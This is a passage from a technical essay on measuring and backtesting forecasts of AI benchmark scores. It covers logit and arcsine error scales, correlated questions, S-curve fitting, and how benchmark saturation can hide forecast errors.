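| Scale | Sampling noise | Effect of misjudging the logit by e |
|---|---|---|
| Score | √(p(1 − p)/n) | p(1 − p) × e |
| Arcsine | 1/(2√n) | ½√(p(1 − p)) × e |
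| Logit | 1/√(np(1 − p)) | e |

On the arcsine scale, overestimating the logit by 0.5 gives an error of 0.12 at a score of 50 percent and 0.03 at 98 percent. The same mistake still looks smaller near the ceiling, though less so than in percentage points. Dividing the last column by the middle one gives √(np(1 − p)) × e on all three scales. Making a small mistake near the ceiling easier to detect requires more questions or harder ones, since no change of scale does this.

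Statisticians disagree about the arcsine for other reasons. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a reply to Warton and Hui, argues that the logit exaggerates differences in variance, and the table supports this. Warton and Hui object that arcsine values have no simple interpretation and that a straight line on this scale can reverse direction when converted back to percentages. In their leaf data, a rising line predicted a loss of 0.42 percent at both 5.35 and 19 days. A rising trend in benchmark scores could similarly reach 100 percent and then fall. Lin and Xu accept the arcsine for displaying individual results but prefer binomial models for combining them. For forecasts, the arcsine is useful for plotting scores with error bars of even length, but the logit is better for measuring progress.

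### When questions are not independent

Critics object that the formulas above understate the noise because they assume that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. A model that misinterprets one passage or problem may get every question based on it wrong.

Miller's answer is a clustered standard error, which adds the links between questions in the same group:

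clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every ordered pair within a group. If a model tends to pass or fail related questions together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, the error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another reading test, RACE-H. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

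If every pair of questions in a group has the same correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the group size. *GYROval* (2026) gives this formula and cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups, because they tend to be too small with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered standard errors unreliable on small tests. After a perfect score, every mark equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero as well.

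Differences in testing software are harder to correct because they can affect every question at once. When they do, the whole test behaves as one group. A correlation of only 0.01 between all pairs of questions would multiply the variance on a 500-question test by six. At a score of 90 percent, the error would never fall below 3 points, however many questions were added. Bakbergenuly and colleagues show that such correlation also biases the logit, even after adding the half. An analyst can't detect the problem from one evaluation, so they have to compare results from several set-ups or score only results from the set-up the forecast specified.

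Averaging several runs of the test reduces only the noise from the model's own inconsistency, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. It does not reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In that example, ten runs of a 30-question test produce 300 answers but are only as precise as one run of 75 questions.

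Treating repeated answers as independent can produce misleading error bars. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated AI judgements of the same answers to estimate how often the judge accepted wrong ones. Binomial intervals, which assume the judgements are independent, missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals, which allow for correlation, contained it in 90 percent of settings on one dataset and 57 percent on a harder one.

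The formulas can also overstate the noise. Wang points out that someone interested only in a particular set of questions can ignore data noise. A forecast of the published GPQA Diamond score concerns a fixed set of 198 questions, and a model that always gave the same answers would always get the same score. Data noise matters when the analyst uses the result to judge wider ability or the pace of progress. Even then, comparing two models on the same questions removes part of it. Wang found that for typical models on HumanEval's 164 questions, pairing the answers and averaging repeated runs reduced the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

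### Choosing a measure

The choice between logit error and deviance depends mainly on the number of failures, or the number of successes if the score is near zero. With at least 25, the logit's standard error is at most about 0.2 for scores near 0 or 100 percent, and the logit error is informative. With 10 to 24, the logit error is still usable if the analyst reports the standard error, which reaches about 0.3, or three months of progress at SWE-bench Verified's 2025 rate. With fewer than 10, deviance is safer. These cut-offs are judgement calls, and they should be higher if the test questions are related to each other.

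| Test size | Score 20–80% | Score 80–95% | Score above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 questions | Point error and deviance | Deviance | Deviance |
| About 200 questions | Logit error | Logit error with standard error | Deviance |
| 500 questions or more | Logit error | Logit error | Logit error with standard error if there are at least 10 failures, otherwise deviance |

The same rules apply in reverse below 20 percent. For a perfect or zero score, the analyst should report the count, the deviance and Wilson's interval, because such a score bounds the estimate of the model's ability on only one side. An analyst who has to average logit errors that include such scores should use the count-based correction and repeat the calculation without those scores. If the ranking of the forecasters changes, the original ranking depended on the perfect and zero scores.

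## Backtesting S-shaped extrapolations of benchmark scores

Analysts can use the error measures described so far to backtest a whole forecasting method. Many methods extend an S-shaped curve beyond the data. With a floor and a ceiling, the curve is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(k(x − m))

Here x is the input, such as the date, and σ is the logistic sigmoid. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. On a four-option test with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 97 percent, the score at the midpoint is 61 percent.

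### The procedure

1. Choose the input. Release dates are public, but a curve fitted to dates assumes that progress will continue at its past rate. The computing power used in training is closer to a cause of progress, but companies no longer disclose it for most leading models. A general measure of ability tends to predict scores better than either, but the analyst has to forecast it first.
2. Fix the floor and ceiling, or let the fit choose them. Fixed values must come from evidence that was available at the forecast origin.
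3. Choose the loss, which is the quantity that the fit minimises.
4. At each forecast origin, fit the curve to the earlier scores and extend it to the chosen horizon. If the input is itself calculated from benchmark scores, that calculation must use the same cut-off date.
5. Score all the forecasts.

The analyst should also test a simple rival method in the same way. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared several, giving each only the results from earlier periods. Repeating the latest result had an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all past results for forecasts a year ahead, and about a fifth lower for forecasts a month ahead. In the monthly test, all five time-series methods, including straight-line extrapolation, had even lower errors, but none of them was an S-curve. An S-curve is therefore worth its extra parameters only if its error is lower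 than that of both a repeated score and a straight line.

### Why early scores barely constrain the ceiling

Far below the midpoint, σ(k(x − m)) is almost equal to e^(k(x − m)). With a floor of 0, the curve becomes

score ≈ ceiling × e^(−km) × e^(kx)

Early scores determine the growth rate k and the product ceiling × e^(−km), where m is the midpoint, but not the ceiling. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by 0.69/k leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* found the same problem with growing clusters of cells. A fit to 22 simulated early measurements showed only that the final size was larger than the sizes already observed.

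The ceiling matters more as the score approaches it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives the derivative of a logistic curve with respect to its ceiling, holding the starting value and growth rate constant. It simplifies to

change in score per point of ceiling = (score/ceiling)² × (1 − e^(−kt))

where t is the time since the start. The last factor is never more than 1. Raising the ceiling by one point therefore moves the curve by at most 0.01 points when the score is a tenth of the ceiling, 0.25 points when it is half and 0.81 points when it is nine-tenths. Near a score of 50 percent, ceilings of 90 and 95 percent produce curves less than 1.6 points apart. That is smaller than the standard error on a 500-question test, so one result can't tell them apart. In a real fit the growth rate can adjust as well, which makes the ceiling even harder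 to find.

Extrapolations improve a lot once the data extend just past the curve's midpoint. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* fitted growth curves to the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Its estimates of the final number of cases converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Outside knowledge also helped, because the mosquito season limited how late the turning point could be. For a benchmark, an audit of faulty questions could provide similar outside knowledge if it was published before the forecast origin.

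Krakauer fitted the 94 percent ceiling for MMLU to only seven scores. It is safer to run the backtest twice, with the ceiling fixed at a different value each time, such as 90 and 100 percent.

### Fitting in points or in logits

Least squares, a common choice of loss, minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data, measured in either points or logits. Converting a small gap from points to logits divides it by p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, and squaring the gap squares that factor too. In a logit fit, a small gap at a score of 1 percent therefore counts about 640 times as much as the same gap in points at 50 percent.

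Minimising the binomial deviance is a compromise because it divides the squared gap by p(1 − p) only once. For tests of equal size, the same gap therefore counts about 25 times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent.

The choice can change the forecast considerably. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark were 1, 20, 40 and 60 percent in four successive years, and the analyst fixes the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 100. The last column shows the forecast if the first score had been 2 percent instead of 1.

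| Loss | Fitted score in year 4 (actual 60%) | Forecast for year 5 | Forecast if the first score was 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gaps in points | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Binomial deviance | 64% | 85% | 84% |
| Squared gaps in logits | 71% | 92% | 90% |

The logit fit is already 11 points too high in the last year of data because the first score strongly influences the line. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the first score from 1 to 2 percent.

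Fitting in logits makes sense when the trend is logistic and the scores near 0 or 100 percent come from large tests. Otherwise the deviance is a better default, since it gives less weight to scores whose logits are noisy. The analyst should choose both the loss and the error measure before seeing the results.

### Six forecasting methods compared

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, introduced in the first section, compared two inputs and three ways of predicting a benchmark score from each. The inputs were a model's release date and the logarithm of its training compute, adjusted to make models with different balances of size and training data comparable.

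The direct methods predicted the benchmark score from the input with a sigmoid fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. The other methods first used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from the input, then used a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score from that measure. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component, or PC-1, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

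Putting a straight line inside a sigmoid produces another sigmoid, so all six methods forecast a sigmoid, always with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent. The methods differed in the data that determined the slope. The two-step methods fitted their straight line to frontier models but their sigmoid to every available model, which gave them more data on how scores rise with ability.

The six benchmarks were IFEval (instruction following), BBH and MUSR (reasoning), the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, and MMLU-Pro. Pimpale and colleagues tested each method on successive groups of models, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups, a design called an expanding window. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points.

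| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding Elo made the date-based forecasts better and the compute-based forecasts much worse. The researchers left out test groups with no frontier models, and the remaining groups had so few that these changes could partly be chance. The ranking of the six methods is therefore uncertain, especially between the best two, which were separated by only a small gap.

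A separate test measured how well each quantity predicted the scores of all models when the quantity's true value was known. The error was 6.8 points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date was the worst predictor in this test but the better input in most of the frontier forecasts, probably because companies keep releasing small, weak models, which makes release date a poorer guide to a typical model's score than to the best model's.

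Some of the test windows lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for three AI agent benchmarks, about ten months ahead. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method had come second in the backtest, but they chose it because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models.

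SWE-bench Verified and Cybench each had separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort developers put into the tools and prompts around a model. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast. The high-elicitation forecasts drew on the best public results, so they are the ones to compare with later records. The outcomes below are the end-of-2025 results from Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey.

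| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual score | Error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points | +0.46 |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | −16.0 points | −0.85 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 | Not applicable |

The root mean square error for the two percentage benchmarks is 12.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. This is weak evidence that the method did worse in live use, because if its errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 9.5 points, two independent forecasts would have an error at least this large about a fifth of the time.

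Including RE-Bench makes the record look worse. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum score of 1.67, and dividing the error by that maximum gives 24 points. This brings the combined error for all three benchmarks to 17 points, which would happen only about 2 percent of the time under the same assumptions. But the comparison is unfair to the method, because the forecast assumed little elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that it might be too conservative. The actual score also covers only five of the seven problems.

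Even without these complications, three outcomes are too few to measure a method's accuracy. If n errors are independent and normally distributed, the relative standard error of their root mean square is roughly 1/√(2n). With three outcomes it is about 40 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent would take 50 outcomes. The three forecasts also aren't independent, because they all rely on the same forecast of Elo ratings.

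The SWE-bench forecast was too high and the Cybench forecast too low. Misjudging general progress would have pushed all three forecasts in the same direction, so the curves linking Elo to the individual benchmarks must also have been wrong. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had so far put far less effort into elicitation for Cybench. Later gains from such effort would have made the Cybench forecast too low.

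The method still did much better than assuming no change. The paper gives 62.2 percent as the best public SWE-bench result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. A forecast that repeated that score would have missed by 18.7 points. The method was slightly closer than the median AI Digest respondent on SWE-bench and Cybench. It was much further off than the median respondent on RE-Bench, where the median forecast was 1.1. The AI Digest survey closed several weeks before the paper came out, so the respondents had less information.

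Pimpale and colleagues expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The 96.0 percent score in July 2026 implies that it reached 90 percent within that interval.

### Boundaries at a given level of computing power

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score given the computing power used to train its base model, the version that developers later refine for particular uses. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid that about 98 percent of models should score at or below. They also fitted the curve's floor and ceiling, keeping both between 0 and 100 percent and never letting the curve fall as computing power rose.

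They preferred this boundary to the highest score because that score depends on how many models people train and can reflect a single odd result. For example, one model built on a one-billion-parameter base model scored 83 percent on BBH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36 percent.

To fit such a boundary, Zhang and colleagues minimised a slightly smoothed version of the pinball loss. If y is a model's score and q is the boundary, the loss for a 98 percent boundary is

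0.98 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.02 × (q − y) if y is below it

A model 10 points above the boundary adds 9.8 to the loss, while one 10 points below adds 0.2. Minimizing the loss therefore places the boundary so that only about 2 percent of models are above it. Ordinary least squares would place it near the average model.

The backtest used thousands of models with downloadable weights and the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each lasting three months, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period's data alone, rather than to all data so far as in an expanding window, and tested it on the next period, which gave three tests per benchmark.

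Besides the pinball loss, they measured coverage error, the actual share of models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98 percent. A negative value means too many new models beat the boundary. The average size of the coverage error across benchmarks and periods was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. The sigmoid's error was 1.8 points on the data used for fitting, so moving to the next period added only 0.4 points.

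On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 points in every test. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models exceeded the boundary in the earliest test. Mathematics scores were rising even at fixed computing power, so a boundary fitted to older models soon became too low.

A boundary that is far too high always meets the 2-point criterion. If no new model beats it, coverage is 100 percent and the error is +2 points, the largest positive value possible. The criterion also allows an error of −2 points, which means that 4 percent of models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. The pinball loss is a useful second check because it also increases with the distance between the scores and the boundary.

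The same weakness affects a later check on 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries generally remained above the best new scores, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. This shows that the boundaries were seldom too low, but it doesn't show that they were accurate.

To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues scored the boundary only at levels of computing power that appeared in both the fitting period and the test period. Their backtest therefore measures whether the relation between computing power and scores drifts over time. It doesn't test whether the curve holds for models trained with more computing power than any before them, although forecasts of the best future score often depend on this.

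The stability may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues found large gains between the first two periods on several benchmarks, including GSM8K. By the third period, all six benchmarks were saturated. A short backtest starting in the third period would have shown stable boundaries on those benchmarks too.

### How often scaling is regular

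In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) got a less encouraging result. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of whether pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can be used to predict task scores. In the regular case, the score follows a straight line when plotted against an exponential function of the loss. Lourie and colleagues found that 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, closely fit this pattern.

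The other 28 tasks were irregular in different ways. Scores on some tasks fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Scores on others were very noisy or had no visible trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then rose, and a sigmoid described them better than a line. The paper calls this last pattern breakthrough scaling.

The 39 percent figure is therefore not the success rate of S-curves. A sigmoid could fit the breakthrough tasks, although Lourie and colleagues note that sigmoids are hard to extrapolate from small models. They also studied how individual models score on individual tasks, while Zhang and colleagues studied the best scores at each level of computing power. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models often scored lower than others trained with less computing power, even though the boundary for fully trained models rose much more consistently, partly because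 their fitted curve can't fall.

Small changes in set-up also altered the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies with different model designs and prompts, and sometimes different numbers of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wider range of losses.

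An analyst running a backtest should choose the benchmarks using only what was known at the forecast origin. If the analyst keeps only the benchmarks whose scores later followed a smooth curve, the average error will be too small. The average should also include the benchmarks that turned out to be irregular, since a forecaster working at the time could not have known which ones they would be.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

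Breakthrough tasks are hard to forecast because the early scores are all close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues give an extreme example from AIME, a mathematics competition. They fitted a plain sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the score of the 32-billion-parameter model. The forecast was close to 100 percent and the actual score was 12 percent, a miss of 88.2 points.

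Sampling noise probably explains much of that miss. Each small model made 600 attempts, ten on each of 60 problems. Much larger samples elsewhere in the paper put their true scores at about 0.18 and 0.67 percent, which would average about one and four correct answers in 600 attempts. A sigmoid through those more precise scores would predict roughly 20 percent for the large model, about 8 points too high instead of 88.

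The paper addresses this by giving models hints, so that even small models score above zero. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third, called logit mixing, combines the model's predictions for each next word with those of a stronger "teacher" model. The hint level H is 0 on the original benchmark and rises as the model gets more help.

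Van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one formula to all the hint levels together:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's computing power or size. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and F is a floor that keeps the score flat until the sigmoid rises above it. The formula assumes that a hint shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape, so the scores of small models with hints can show the steep part of the curve. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

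Across GSM8K, AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The most detailed test used a series of models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of computing power. The hinted forecast, based on models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power, came within 3 points of the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9 percent. A plain sigmoid fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computing power.

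The improvement comes mainly from the hinted scores, not from the floor or the other extra parameters. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the same formula to scores from hints that gave the correct answer with probability H. With these hints, two models that both score zero without hints have identical scores at every hint level, so the scores can't be used to tell which model is better. The resulting forecasts were very poor.

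A two-step method didn't solve the problem either. The researchers first predicted how well a larger model would predict the text of worked solutions, then converted that prediction into a GSM8K score. When they fitted both steps to the small models, the errors were between 16 and 24 points, because the second step still relied on scores near zero. The two-step methods of Pimpale and colleagues would have the same problem on a benchmark that no existing model could solve.

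To use hints, the analyst has to run the models on modified tasks and needs a correct worked solution to each one, so published scores aren't enough. Repeated training runs matter too. With logit mixing, the average error was 3.3 points when most scores were averages over three separately trained models, but 10.2 points with only the original runs, mostly one per level of computing power.

The main comparison was also limited to model families in which some models scored zero on the original benchmark and others scored above zero. An analyst can't always know in advance that a new benchmark will produce such a mix of scores.

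The hinted method helps with the start of the S-curve, but it doesn't reveal the benchmark's ceiling. With logit mixing, for example, every model's score approaches the teacher's as the hints get stronger, so the fitted upper limit reflects the teacher's score. A forecast of scores above 90 percent would still need separate evidence about how many tasks a model can pass.

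## How saturation hides forecast failures in a backtest

A forecasting method can do well in a backtest because the benchmarks were near their ceilings when the outcomes were measured. The errors are then small whether or not the method predicted the pace of progress correctly.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark starts at 50 percent. A forecaster expects the score's logit to rise by 2 a year, but it rises by 4.

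| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual score | Point error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | −15.0 | −1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 98.2% | −10.1 | −2 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.97% | −1.8 | −4 |

The forecaster expects progress at half its actual speed. The logit error keeps growing, but the point error shrinks to 1.8 as the forecast and the actual score both approach 100 percent. By then the forecaster expects about 54 failures per 3,000 tasks, while the model fails about one.

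Saturation hides slowdowns in the same way, for example when the forecaster still expects the logit to rise by 2 a year but it rises by only 1.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual score | Point error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | +15.0 | +1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | +10.1 | +2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 98.2% | +1.8 | +4 |

Judged only by the last row of each table, the two forecasts would look equally good, although the predicted rate of progress was half the actual rate in one and double in the other.

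The point error peaks at about 15 in both examples. If the score starts at 50 percent, a forecast that gets the rate wrong by a factor of two can't be off by more than that at any horizon. A lower starting score allows larger errors. If the score in the first example had started at 1.8 percent, the forecast would have been 38 points too low after one year. But after four years, the error would again be only 1.8 points.

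### Errors that seem to shrink over time

Forecasts normally get worse as the horizon lengthens, but in the first example, the two-year forecasts have less than a fifth of the point error of the one-year forecasts.

Moving the forecast origin forward creates a similar illusion. Suppose the forecaster makes a new one-year forecast when the score is 98.2 percent, still expecting the logit to rise by 2. The forecast is 99.75 percent and the actual score is 99.97 percent. The error has fallen from 10.1 points the year before to 0.2, so the method seems to have improved almost fiftyfold, but the logit error is −2 in both years.

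### Averaging over many benchmarks

Backtests usually combine errors from several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, calculated a single error for each method across six benchmarks and three test periods. If most of the benchmarks are saturated, this combined error can hide a large error on the others. In the following invented backtest, four old benchmarks are close to their ceilings and one new benchmark is not.

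| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Actual score | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four old benchmarks | 98% | 98% | 99% | −1 |
| New benchmark | 40% | 50% | 70% | −20 |

The mean absolute error is 4.8 points, and the median is 1 point. The root mean square error, at 9.0 points, is still less than half the large miss. Adding five more old benchmarks with 1-point errors would reduce the mean to 2.9 points without improving the method.

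Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the logit rises by 2 a year on every benchmark and the horizon is two years. A "fast" method forecasts a rise of 4 a year, twice the actual rate. A "slow" method forecasts 1.5 a year, a quarter too low.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Actual score | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four old benchmarks | 50% | 98.2% | 99.97% (+1.8) | 95.3% (−2.9) |
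| New benchmark | 1.8% | 50% | 98.2% (+48.2) | 26.9% (−23.1) |

The fast method has a smaller median error than the slow method, at 1.8 points against 2.9, even though its logit error is four times as large on every benchmark. Its mean error is larger, at 11.1 points against 7.0, but if the analyst leaves out the new benchmark, its mean error is smaller too.

The fast method benefits from the cap on scores, because any method that predicts a score near 100 will have a small error on a saturated benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores between 98.2 and 99.2 percent on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule that ignored the data and always predicted 99 percent would be within 0.8 points of all five.

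### Why long backtests favour old benchmarks

An analyst who fits a curve to four yearly scores and then forecasts the next three needs seven years of results. A benchmark with such a long record has had time to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old, compared with 42.9 percent of those released within the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that choosing older benchmarks fills a backtest with saturated ones.

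Developers' reporting habits narrow the choice further. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, from seven companies for results on agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps. Only about a third of these results were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model, meaning that both used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and testing software. A new benchmark may therefore lack a usable series of scores while forecasts of it could still be badly wrong.

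Saturation can also affect a method's inputs. Pimpale and colleagues note that PC-1, their combined measure of ability, saturates once all the benchmarks used to calculate it have saturated.

### The saturation index

An analyst might try to solve these problems by removing saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues provide an index that could serve as the filter. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

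SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. The usual standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that very large test sets don't dominate the results. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large.

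On Math-500, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is 1 point and the formula gives an uncertainty of 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were very high.

The index is a poor filter for a backtest because top scores can cluster tightly far below 100 percent. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79 percent. The filter would remove it, even though forecasts of its future scores could still miss by 20 points. The filter can also keep a benchmark that it should remove. If the best model scored 99 percent on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scored 90, the index would be only 0.16, so the filter would keep the benchmark even though a forecast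 of the best score could be at most 1 point too high.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a lower ceiling because readers disagree about what a good answer is. If so, some clusters of scores will stay far below 100 percent.

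But two other examples show how much progress can follow a high index. Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores for GPQA Diamond that run from 82.9 to 87.7 percent, which gives an index of 0.88 for 198 questions. GPT-6 Astra later scored 96.0 percent, raising the odds of a correct answer from about 7:1 to 24:1. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best entries on the official leaderboard solved between 76 and 80 percent of tasks in April 2026, according to Dong and colleagues. Three months later, Anthropic reported 96.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, though it used its own testing set-up.

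A benchmark's category also depends heavily on the index's settings. Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with different settings and found that the ranking of benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But when they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category. This change would lower Math-500's index from 0.92 to 0.14, moving it from the highest category to the second-lowest. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3 percent of benchmarks in the same category. An analyst who removes every benchmark above 0.7 would therefore remove a different set under another reasonable setting.

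The index also depends on how evaluators score the tasks. Dong and colleagues calculated a version that compares models task by task on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The index was 0.07 with the official contest scores, but 1.00 when they marked the same runs as pass or fail based on whether the model beat the median human. Nearly half of the runs had beaten the median human, and the pass-or-fail rule ignored by how much.

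### The danger of selecting by outcome

Even a perfect measure of saturation would bias the backtest if the analyst calculated it from the final scores and used it to exclude benchmarks. Benchmarks saturate partly because progress is faster than expected, so removing the saturated ones leaves a sample in which progress was unusually slow.

Suppose four benchmarks start at 50 percent. Over the next year their logits rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, giving scores of 73, 88, 95.3 and 98.2 percent. Nobody could have known in advance which would rise fastest, so a sensible forecaster expects a rise of 2.5 for each. A more cautious forecaster expects 1.5. The table shows each forecaster's mean absolute logit error before and after the analyst drops the benchmarks that ended above 95 percent.

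| Expected rise | All four benchmarks | Without scores above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 logits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 logits | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The cautious forecaster scores worse on the full set but better after the cut. A forecaster who knew about the cut in advance would have a reason to predict less progress than they expected.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster reports the predictable part exactly and has an average error of 0.64. Another, called the extremist, always adds 2.5 to it and has an average error of 2.51. But if the comparison covers only the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Dropping saturated benchmarks keeps the lower outcomes, so it rewards forecasts that are too low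 instead.

Sorting results by outcome can mislead even if the analyst keeps them all. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts daily sales. Items that sold nothing always look overestimated, since no forecast of sales can be below zero. Similarly, a benchmark with a perfect score always looks underestimated unless the forecast was exactly 100 percent. Tichy recommends grouping results by the forecast instead. If the forecasts are well-calibrated predictions of the average outcome, the outcomes in each group should average close to the forecast.

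Applying the filter at the forecast origin avoids selecting benchmarks by outcome. For example, a backtest might include every benchmark whose best score at that point was between 10 and 80 percent. This rule is the same for every method and doesn't depend on how fast the benchmark later improved. It is also more relevant than the saturation index because it is based on how much room the score has left.

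Screening at the origin works best for short horizons. The benchmarks in the worked examples started at 50 percent, so they would pass almost any such filter, but two years later one of them was at 99.97 percent. A stricter filter could use past growth to exclude benchmarks likely to saturate before the outcome date. This is still fair if the analyst fixes the rule in advance. The filter will sometimes be wrong, and the analyst has to keep any benchmarks that saturate unexpectedly.

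### Checks that keep every benchmark

Splitting the results by score range shows whether a good average comes mainly from saturated benchmarks. When comparing methods, the analyst should split by the score at the forecast origin, because splitting by the forecast score could put the same benchmark in different groups for different methods. In the first pooled example, the error is 1 point for benchmarks that started above 80 percent and 20 points for the one that started below. The analyst should also report the number of benchmarks in each group, because an error based on one benchmark is weak evidence about the method.

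Another check is to compare the method with a forecast of no change. In the same example, repeating the starting score would have missed by 1 point on each old benchmark and by 30 points on the new one. The method therefore beat the no-change forecast on only one of the five benchmarks, the new one. The scaled error described earlier expresses this comparison as a single number by dividing the method's error by the error of a simple forecast.

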